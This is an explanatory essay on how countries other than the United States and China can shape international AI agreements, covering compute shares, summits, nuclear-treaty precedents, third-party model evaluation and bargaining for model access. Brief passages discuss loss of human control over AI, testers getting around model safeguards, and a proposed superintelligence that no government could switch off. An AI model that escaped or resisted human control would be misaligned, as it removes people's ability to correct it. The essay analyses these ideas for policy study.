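# The role of third countries in international AI agreements, and whether they can keep AI advancing without one state dominating it

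## Third countries and where AI capability sits

In debates over international AI agreements, third countries are all states other than the United States and China, which lead AI development. They include rich states such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands and poorer ones such as Kenya, Vietnam and Moldova. American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so any agreement on how companies build or use these systems has to bind the United States and China first. It would also affect third countries, whose hospitals, banks and ministries use the same systems. It is an open question how much say third countries can have in such an agreement.

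Third countries with enough money, industry, talent or diplomatic weight to affect the outcome are called middle powers. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on the threshold, and writers on AI mostly use the term for advanced economies. *Capability club*, a February 2026 essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, lists the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. But wealth is an imperfect guide to which countries qualify. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

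A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers use a fixed threshold to identify these models. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. France and Canada are borderline cases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below the threshold as of July 2026.

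Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, a series of policy briefs, also counts cloud access as compute, which matters because a company can rent machines in a country where it owns none. Verification is any process that parties to an agreement use to check whether the others are complying. The familiar example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared his proposed AI institution to the agency.

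A state dominates AI when it controls frontier models so completely that other states cannot refuse its terms. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) distinguishes dependence from subordination in nearly the same way. A country that buys all its AI abroad is dependent, and it becomes subordinate when it can no longer refuse the demands that come with the sale.

### How unequal the distribution is

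According to the most widely circulated figures, from ECFR, the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 leading models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. The 90% figure matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gave the United States about three-quarters of total AI supercomputer performance and China 15%.

In *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the research institute Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all third countries. The American lead is growing. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports from the same data that the US share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

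The 10% and 18% figures are not comparable, because the older one covers the supercomputers in one database and the newer one counts chips wherever they are located. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that third countries are catching up. Chips in a third country may also be controlled by foreign companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes ByteDance using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, which gave it legal access to top-tier hardware despite US export limits. Third countries therefore probably control much less compute than the 18% located on their soil.

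Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch keeps adding to the underlying list, and a later count by South Korea's science ministry, reported by Brookings, puts the top three at 59, 35 and 8. Both counts overstate third countries' position at the frontier, because a model can be listed for being highly cited or historically significant without being a frontier model. Weighting the models by training compute removes most of this overstatement. On a dashboard that the writer Dror Poleg built from the same database, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute as of August 2026.

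China is also a distant second to the United States in computing power, though it is a close second in the number of notable models. 何 reports that China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing performance, because it relies on weaker chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute the country has. A third country that counts on playing the two suppliers against each other has some reason to worry about how long both will remain options.

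According to an Oxford University analysis reported in the trade magazine Mreža (*Globalna AI računalna središta*), only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI, and only 24 have compute relevant to training advanced models. That leaves around 160 members of the United Nations with neither.

### Three meanings of domination

People who warn of AI domination may mean that a state owns the best model, that it controls who can use such a model or buy the chips to run one, or that it writes the rules under which everyone else buys, builds and cooperates. A state that did all three would have dominance in the sense above. Often a state does one without the others, and a country can escape one kind of domination while remaining subject to another.

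Japan is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI models. Noetra, a venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing Japanese models for robotics and industry, and no foreign laboratory could withdraw a model that Noetra had trained itself. But its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which, as Brookings notes, leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction. Japan would therefore still depend on the United States for access to chips, even if it no longer relied on foreign models.

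Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run the models. Chinese companies release near-frontier models this way, at very low marginal cost to the user. An export order can't take away a model that a government has already downloaded. But that government still doesn't have the best model, and a Chinese company (or the Chinese government) will decide whether the next version is released on the same terms.

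A country with plenty of suppliers can still be bound by another state's rules. Kazakhstan has signed the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, and has also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling recipients that they could not combine Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would ever send it. If they did, the US government would be deciding which other initiatives Kazakhstan may belong to. A country's own rule-making does not protect it in the other two respects either. The EU has the most developed AI law of any third party, but its residents still lost access to two Anthropic models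 in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led the company to suspend the models for all users.

### The double aim

Third countries mostly want AI to keep advancing and to share in its benefits, without one state controlling it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by leaders from countries including Norway and Kenya, reflects both aims in asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". Many governments care more about getting a share of the benefits. Schwab and colleagues observe that much domestic AI policy in the jurisdictions they mapped focuses on compute access, skills, local-language capability and industrial strategy, which many governments find more pressing than risk. ECFR likewise judges that most middle powers have little interest in joint regulation for now and would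 rather promote innovation, citing Japan and India as examples.

Keeping AI advancing and preventing one state from dominating it can conflict. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If that rate continues, a country that holds 1% of the total and doubles its stock every year will have four times as much compute after two years, but less than 0.4% of the world's total. The fourfold increase matters more for reading X-rays or tutoring children in the national language, while the shrinking share may matter more for bargaining with the United States. Fast progress can therefore leave a country better off but in a weaker bargaining position. The rising American share of new compute suggests that growth has not reduced the imbalance between countries so far. However, open-weight models give countries access to capabilities they could never have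 trained themselves, so shares of hardware overstate the gap in what people can actually use.

Restraint has the opposite problem, since it may lock in the present order. How far it does so depends on what the parties agree to restrain. A halt to new data centres would keep the distribution at about the present 72, 10 and 18%, and the leaders would keep every model they had already trained. A ceiling on how capable new models may be would let countries below it narrow the gap while the leaders waited, provided they could afford to. That would give the leaders a reason to resist a ceiling, or to ask for one so far above the followers that it made no difference. Third countries therefore have an interest in which design is negotiated.

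### Why third countries disagree among themselves

Third countries may not all want the same design. A few of them supply the AI industry. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits, South Korean firms lead in the memory that sits beside the processor, and Japan provides wafers and other materials. These steps are chokepoints because few firms or countries can perform them, so withholding them hurts the rest. Poorer countries are entering the industry too. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from one to eight percent in ten years. Suppliers have the most leverage of any third countries, and they also earn the most from the AI race. Exports of the goods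 AI depends on doubled between 2014 and 2025 to $3.8 trillion, according to The Asset's *AI rewires trade* (2026). A treaty that slowed the building of data centres would reduce suppliers' orders.

Hosts of data centres, such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and India, need permission to import chips and would like customers from both camps. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world, showed them how exposed this makes them. The US government rescinded it in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* names Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates as countries whose AI plans depended on wider access to compute. Their interest in strict verification is mixed. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded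 only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern that Epoch finds consistent with large-scale smuggling. Close tracking of chips would hurt businesses in Malaysia that profit from any smuggling, but it might also make the country a more trusted place to build data centres.

Countries that mainly import models want low prices, a supply that won't be cut off and more than one seller. Rivalry between the leading states suits them as long as they don't have to choose a side. Countries with hardly any compute have more basic needs, and they could easily lose out in schemes that middle powers design for themselves. Brookings, for instance, proposes that members of a middle-power coalition receive rights to shared computing in proportion to the money, technology, energy, data or purchasing commitments they contribute. This is a sensible way to hold a coalition together, but countries that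 lack these resources would gain little from it.

Many countries belong to more than one of these groups. South Korea, for example, sells memory chips, buys American models and trains its own. Third countries have also used chokepoints against each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Liu recounts that South Korea responded by building up domestic producers. Any effort to get third countries to act together has to account for this history as well as for the two leaders.

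There are five main views of what third countries should do. The first is that they should write the terms of an agreement and check compliance themselves, because neither the United States nor China will trust the other's inspectors. The second, more modest, is that they should bargain for dependable access to the models that American and Chinese companies already make. The third is that middle powers should pool their money, chips and researchers to build a frontier model together. The fourth, held by those who consider the race itself the danger, is that third countries should use trade and market rules to restrain both leaders. The fifth is that only the United States and China can settle the matter, with third countries in a minor supporting role.

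## The case for third countries as authors and verifiers of an agreement

The first view concerns states that want AI to keep improving but have no prospect of building the best models themselves. Supporters argue that such a state has little to gain from terms that favour either the United States or China, so both could accept a text it drafts or a report its experts sign. If either of the two wrote the draft, the other's officials would search it for hidden advantages. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, adds a simpler reason for outsiders to act. In an interview a few days before he launched an appeal at the UN, he argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

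Supporters suggest that third countries could bring the parties together, draft terms, test models, host the sites where checks take place, and supply inspectors. Almost any government can host talks, but testing a frontier model takes scarce staff and the developer's cooperation. Some third countries also have a stake in the race. The Netherlands earns money from it through ASML, and the United Arab Emirates wants chips for its data centres. For the argument to work, a third country needs interests that don't line up with one leader against the other. That condition is easier to meet than perfect neutrality, but it still rules out some close allies.

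### Convening

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed its declaration that frontier models could cause serious harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Safety became less central at later summits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement in Paris in February 2025, and India focused its February 2026 summit in New Delhi on development and wider access. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

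The summits changed some behaviour. The US government announced its own AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and several companies that had no published risk framework wrote one after the Seoul summit. But the second Trump administration later renamed the institute and narrowed its brief, and no summit has limited what any company may train or release.

The UN has moved more slowly and with more members. A timeline from un.dk traces its mandate to two 2024 texts, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. To follow up on them, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel is allowed to describe risks but not to prescribe policy. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. In June the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm.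 As far as the public record shows, neither leading state has changed a rule in response to the panel's work.

In April 2025, Singapore convened researchers instead of governments. Scientists from American and Chinese institutions, among others, agreed on a list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus, which covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. American and Chinese experts will evidently work on a common text in a third country when the text is technical and non-binding. The Consensus has had no visible effect on the American or Chinese government's rules.

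### Drafting: the nuclear precedent

Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons is the best example of a small state writing terms that great powers later adopted. In October 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly. More delegations abstained on its key paragraph than voted for it, so he withdrew the draft and tried again the next year. The Soviet Union abstained in 1959, and the United States abstained in 1960, when the text included a voluntary interim ban that nobody could verify. The 1961 version dropped the ban and asked nuclear states only to refrain from "relinquishing control" of their weapons, which allowed American weapons to stay on allied soil as long as Americans kept custody. The Assembly adopted this version unanimously as resolution 1665, and the first two articles of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty follow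 it closely.

Neither superpower changed course at once. The United States kept planning a NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, which Soviet negotiators saw as a way to give West Germany access to the bomb. Soviet objections and quarrels within NATO led President Johnson to let the plan lapse in the mid-1960s, and a treaty became possible only after that. Ireland contributed a formula that both sides could use once they wanted one.

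The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee gave third countries a formal seat in disarmament talks. It began work in Geneva in March 1962 with five members from each bloc and eight non-aligned states: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The United States and the Soviet Union were its permanent co-chairs. Within a month or so, the eight proposed a compromise on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. National monitoring stations would send their data to an international commission of scientists, and a state could invite the commission to visit the site of a suspicious event. Both superpowers accepted the proposal as a basis for talks, then disagreed about whether a state could refuse a visit. In 1963 they and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from outside the other's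 territory. The treaty didn't cover underground tests or create the commission. This is an awkward precedent for third-party verification, because the leading states seriously considered the proposal and then chose a treaty they could verify themselves.

The eight had more success with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1965 they drafted the General Assembly resolution that set out principles for it, including a balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons. The identical drafts that the two superpowers submitted in August 1967 had no article committing them to disarmament talks. Mexico, Sweden and others pressed for one, and Article VI obliges the parties to pursue such talks in good faith, though it sets no deadline and no body enforces it. India, one of the eight, considered the treaty so unequal that it has never signed.

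The Irish formula suited the superpowers because it asked them to withhold something they mostly wanted to withhold anyway, and it restrained everybody else more. An AI agreement on the same pattern would probably be the easiest kind for Washington and Beijing to accept, and it would preserve their lead. Third countries that want to avoid dominance would therefore have to ask for more than Ireland did. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, shows what they might ask for. It would cover both control of global risks and a fair distribution of the income from AI in one agreement, on the ground that national policies and markets won't deliver either on their own.

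### The September 2026 call

The most prominent text drafted so far is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. Støre gathered signatures partly by text message. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that Canada would join.

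The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
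3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

Only the second is largely within the signatories' power. The first needs legislation, because a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. That legislation matters most in the countries where frontier developers work, and almost none of those developers work in the countries that signed. The third is weaker than some press accounts suggest. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a body that would verify compliance, but an institution could "enable" verification merely by approving methods and leaving inspection to others. The call creates no agency, names no thresholds and sets up no testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026), so governments would still have to negotiate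 all of these.

The signatories' condition that oversight must not widen the gap between countries reflects a reasonable worry. If only a handful of rich countries can evaluate a model, the others must either wait for their results or use the model untested. A regime that labels a model dangerous also gives its owner a defensible reason not to export it. But the signatories' requests do little to meet the condition. They offer poorer countries access to expertise and evaluation, which would help Kenya judge a model that someone is willing to sell it, but do not address access to models or compute.

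The organisers deliberately left out any request for a slowdown or pause, according to Infocom, a Greek outlet drawing on Politico's interview with Stubb. They wanted rules that would let countries keep using and developing the technology. Stubb said that he and Støre don't see AI in catastrophic terms, though he was particularly worried about AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal autonomous systems. The omission made the text easier to sign for governments that want more AI, such as the Emirates and Singapore. It also avoided the problem that a halt would freeze the present distribution of compute. The threshold clause leaves some room for restraint later, since states that meet because a model has crossed the threshold could decide to stop development at that point.

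Twenty-two leaders signed on launch day. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts them as coming from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The list stayed open, and later reports mention more than 30 leaders but disagree about whether France is among them. France, Britain, Italy, Poland, Japan, India and South Korea were not among the launch signatories, so the Netherlands was the only main chokepoint supplier that had signed. France was still interested in the issue, since Reporter.gr describes President Macron discussing AI regulation with Carney at about the same time, while his government was asking the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

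The United States and China did not sign either. Stubb told Politico that he hoped to build enough momentum to bring both in, and that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He would prefer a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN.

### Evaluating models, and the theory of brokerage

A third country needs only goodwill to convene talks, but to act as an evaluator, it also needs the parties to believe its results. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) offers a theory of why they might.

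It begins with the claim that large AI models are opaque and will stay so. Even someone with access to all of a model's parameters often can't say why it produced a given answer. Methods for explaining outputs mostly work after the fact, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. In one well-known case, a model misclassified huskies as wolves because there was snow in the background, a flaw its accuracy score wouldn't reveal. Companies and governments also have commercial and security reasons to keep models closed. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as testing, audits, documentation and incident reports. Drug regulators similarly rely on trials and later monitoring when they approve a medicine whose workings nobody fully understands.

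Tran argues that authority moves from the engineers who understand a model to the institutions that certify it. When two rivals can't credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises, outsiders can take on some of this authority. "Technological swing states", which have technical skill and ties to both rivals but can't impose rules on either, are best placed to do so. Influence that comes from acting as an intermediary between parties who don't trust each other is called brokerage.

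Tran's three cases show third countries gaining influence in different ways.

- **South Korea** delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants.
- **Singapore** works with each power on selected tasks. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and industry groups have adopted it as a template. Much of the region's data also passes through its cables and data centres.
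- **India** works on what the rules are for. As host of the G20 in 2023 it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

These examples show real influence, but none shows a third country certifying one rival's AI to the other, which the case for third-party evaluators requires. South Korea's waivers had nothing to do with checking AI models and depended on American discretion. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Tran also cites South Korea's favoured status under the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that companies never had to follow. Singapore's framework comes closest because it concerns audit and disclosure, but companies adopt it voluntarily, which is little evidence of whether Chinese officials would accept a Singaporean certificate for an American model. Tran is fairly open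 about these limits and disclaims a fully specified causal theory.

The theory also has an internal tension, because the states with the best network position may not be the most eager to write a treaty. Countries that hedge gain from ambiguity. South Korea's waivers were valuable because the two powers had not settled their dispute, and an agreement with clear terms would remove some of that value. Of Tran's three countries, only Singapore signed the September call at launch. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a drug regulator can keep a product off the market, while a broker with no power over either rival can only withhold its approval.

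Britain's AI Security Institute is the most developed working example of a third-country evaluator. It has tested American companies' models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they repaired safeguards after its testers found ways around them. Changing leading developers' behaviour is more than most of the diplomacy achieved. But the companies give the institute access voluntarily. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the labs to be transparent and offered the institute's help with evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain is also a close intelligence ally of the United States, so Beijing would have good reason to want another country's signature beside Britain's.

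A more basic problem is that evaluators may not be able to tell whether a model is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute told Burnham in a letter that month that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A trusted evaluator can honestly report that it doesn't know whether a model is safe, which helps a government decide whether to proceed but is a poor basis for certifying that a rival has complied with an agreement.

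### Hosting facilities and supplying inspectors

The remaining roles are the least developed. A third country could host a neutral data centre, with hardware and software that rival states have both checked so that both can trust what it computes. Singapore has the cables and the technical staff for one. Its existing large data centres are unsuitable as they are because American companies operate them (Tran lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft), and Chinese officials are unlikely to consider them neutral. Norway has clean energy and wants more compute. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the two governments agreed to explore secure hosting of national computing and to share methods for testing AI. The statement does not cover verification between rivals, and under its terms it creates no legal rights or obligations.

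Supplying inspectors is the role with the longest history outside AI. Since 1961 two Swedes, an Egyptian, a Japanese and an Argentine have headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the nuclear powers have long accepted a national of a non-nuclear state leading the inspectorate. AI inspectors would be harder to find, because much of the relevant experience is inside the companies they would inspect, though some exists elsewhere. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that 463 experts from 34 countries signed a letter in October 2026 asking for an international body to standardise methods of containing AI models and to record failures. The number of countries is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how many of the signatories could audit a frontier training run.

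### What followed the call

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the call on the day of the launch and repeated its request for an institution. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) adds that he also welcomed a brief from the UN scientific panel on the loss of human control over AI. The same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that fast progress was no reason to constrain AI with new structures of global governance, according to Reporter.gr. But the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies the US government would have to regulate under the call, asked at the UN that week for a global body to set standards.

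Europe's position was not entirely consistent. Von der Leyen had signed an appeal for a new international institution, but *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями (2026)* reports that in October her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied to the experts' letter by saying that the EU's AI Act already gave enough protection. It also reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an "international technology stability board". The board resembles the body for "technological stability" that Carney had proposed to help set rules and limits.

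Britain, which had stayed off the launch list, then adopted much of the content. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027. Its four guardrails are that people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. He offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Støre had asked for this kind of forum in September because he thought the G7 and G20 could be more focused than the UN. Another advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China are both members.

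Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's proposal. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports the endorsement and also reports that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first called for pacing frontier AI development. As of early December, neither leading state had changed a rule on frontier models because of Amodei's call. The US and Chinese governments had opened talks without third countries.

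### The objection that declarations bind nobody

Many analysts told the *Wall Street Journal* that a global standards body would have little effect without the American and Chinese governments behind it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, was friendlier to the call, but he also said in *Statement* (2026) that the moment required practical solutions. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects to the whole approach, arguing in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He says the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

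The best reply is that declarations provide a text ready for when the leaders want an agreement. Ireland's resolutions bound nobody either, but seven years after the last of them the superpowers put its substance into a treaty. If a serious accident made American and Chinese leaders want an agreement quickly, they would probably turn to a draft that dozens of governments had already endorsed. This seems right, but it shows only that third countries are useful if something else changes the leaders' minds, not how third countries could change them.

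Spielkamp's point about time is harder to answer. Ireland took three years to get from a withdrawn draft to a unanimous resolution. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI compute would grow about 36-fold in that time. The Manchester summit is scheduled for 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

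Supporters can answer that the signatories don't have to wait for a treaty to carry out their second request. They could agree on a common form for reporting incidents and pool their evaluators, and those with large markets could make independent testing a condition of sale. A shared record of failures would be useful even if the United States and China never joined, and any later inspectorate could build on it. Creating it would also test how serious the signatories are, because they would have to act themselves instead of asking others to.

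## The case for bargaining for access to the leading states' models

Supporters of the second view doubt that third countries can do much about what American and Chinese companies build, and would rather these countries secure access to it. Third countries would offer chips, data-centre sites, investment or diplomatic support in exchange for an access guarantee, which is a commitment by a state or company to keep supplying a foreign customer with frontier models on stated terms. ECFR treats guaranteed access as a middle power's first priority, because the economic gains from AI and effective protection from cyberattacks depend on it.

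AI companies want foreign customers, so buying a model normally takes no diplomacy. But customers have no assurance that the supply will continue, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it briefly stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. Bargaining for access lets AI keep advancing, since nobody has to slow down. Whether it also prevents one state from dominating depends on whether the customer can still refuse the supplier's demands.

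### Forethought's two-stage plan

The most ambitious version of this view appeared in 2026 in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It starts from the premise that American companies will probably develop superintelligence first, in American data centres and under US jurisdiction, and that the United States might then produce as much as 99% of the world's output. The plan is for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to give the United States the help it needs to stay ahead of China, and to insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return.

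In the first stage, these countries keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly. Forethought suggests that access to frontier models might be enough to keep them prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, labour, expertise, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of those are outside the United States. Suppose AI companies are all American and keep 20% of the gains from AI, while foreigners own 70% of the other inputs. Foreigners then receive 56% of the gains, but they would receive only 14% if the companies kept 80%. Competition between AI companies tends to lower the companies' share. But more capable AI would replace many of the things it now depends on, starting with human expertise. The argument is therefore more convincing for the AI of the next few years than for superintelligence.

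Some of the methods Forethought proposes for securing access would fail if the US government were hostile. A country could host data centres for an AI company in exchange for guaranteed access, which would strengthen the company's position against its own government. But a US export order binds an American company wherever its machines are. Buying shares in the company has the same weakness, because shareholders can't overrule an export order. Heavy use of American models makes a cut-off expensive for the seller, but the cut-off would probably do more harm to a country whose hospitals relied on those models. Supporting US foreign policy gives Washington a reason to keep its allies strong, but it gives the allies leverage only if they are willing to withdraw that support.

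Much therefore depends on having another supplier, and China is the only one Forethought sees. It argues that if the United States refuses access, middle powers should be prepared to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though it admits that this is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable. The threat would worry Washington because China is short of compute and would gain a lot from those sales. But the same shortage would limit how much frontier AI China could supply at first, and countries that switched might lose American models before they had a replacement. Japan and South Korea would also risk losing the American military protection they depend on. A US government that took the threat seriously might offer middle powers better terms, or speed up its efforts to replace their chips with domestic ones.

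Forethought proposes that allies later demand kill switches on US data centres. It worries that the United States might accept chips in exchange for access, then break the deal once superintelligence had made its allies unnecessary. The switches would let allies punish this by destroying the data centres. The idea addresses a real problem with long-term guarantees, but a government strong enough to break the deal might also be able to disable the switches. Using them would be an attack on a nuclear power, so the threat is hardly credible in response to a higher price or a late delivery. Destroying the data centres would also cut off every other country they served.

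The second stage is a fallback in case the United States pulls far ahead anyway. Middle powers would first demand a pause or slowdown, which the US government might refuse. They would also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help its owner subdue other states. It could make Americans as rich as they liked, but never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought's optimistic case is that the United States would give up little by agreeing, since seizing control of other nations isn't an important American goal. In return, its allies would cooperate economically and would not threaten its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

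Someone would have to define what the superintelligence must refuse to do. Invasion is an easy case, but governments also use sanctions, espionage and tariffs against each other, and a small country may regard any of these as an attack on its sovereignty. The United States would give up more with each one the rule covers.

To check the refusal from outside, inspectors would start with the developer's written rules for the model, which the company could publish. They could then observe the training run and test whether the finished model refuses when someone asks it to plan a blockade or disable a foreign power grid. All this is difficult but conceivable. Because large models are opaque, however, these checks would not show that the model would refuse in untested situations. The inspectors would also have to establish that the US government couldn't retrain the model, switch it off, or train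 a more powerful one without the rule. Forethought compares this to working out who would win a civil war. Observing one training run wouldn't be enough, because a government might have a second model the inspectors didn't know about.

If the refusal were truly binding, American officials would have permanently handed military and political power to an AI. Forethought acknowledges that this might seem insane to them. It might not appeal to other governments either, since the leaders who signed the September 2026 call asked for more control over frontier AI, and no government could switch this system off. Forethought expects a gradual handover at best, with no clear point at which humans lose the ability to take back control. An inspector could therefore never certify that the promise had just become binding.

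In the more practical part of the second stage, Forethought suggests what third countries could ask for now, before the United States pulls further ahead. They could press for transparency about the written rules of AI systems that the US government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Both would be useful even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Forethought concedes that the plan has a safety drawback, because alerting middle powers to the stakes could speed up AI development.

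### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country should offer for access depends on how much better the best models are than open-source or other cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, call this gap the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. They combine it with the speed of progress at the frontier to set out four scenarios.

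Fast progress with a large premium produces what the Carnegie researchers call Chokepoint World. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, and the US lead over China grows. The United States can then restrict access to the best models and has a reason to, especially if they have military uses. The best option for some countries is to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. Forethought's plan is essentially a strategy for this world.

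The strategies for the other three scenarios follow fairly directly from the two variables. In Tiered Access, the premium is large but progress is slow, so a country has time to negotiate its way into the favoured group and build something worth trading. In Transform or Die, progress is fast but cheap models keep up, so access is easy to get, including for hostile states and criminals. The advantage goes to countries that reorganise their economies and defences quickly. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the premium is small, so the main task is getting hospitals and factories to use AI well. The British defence think tank RUSI already recommends something like this to Britain and Canada. Its *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models close to the best are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, though not for some military applications.

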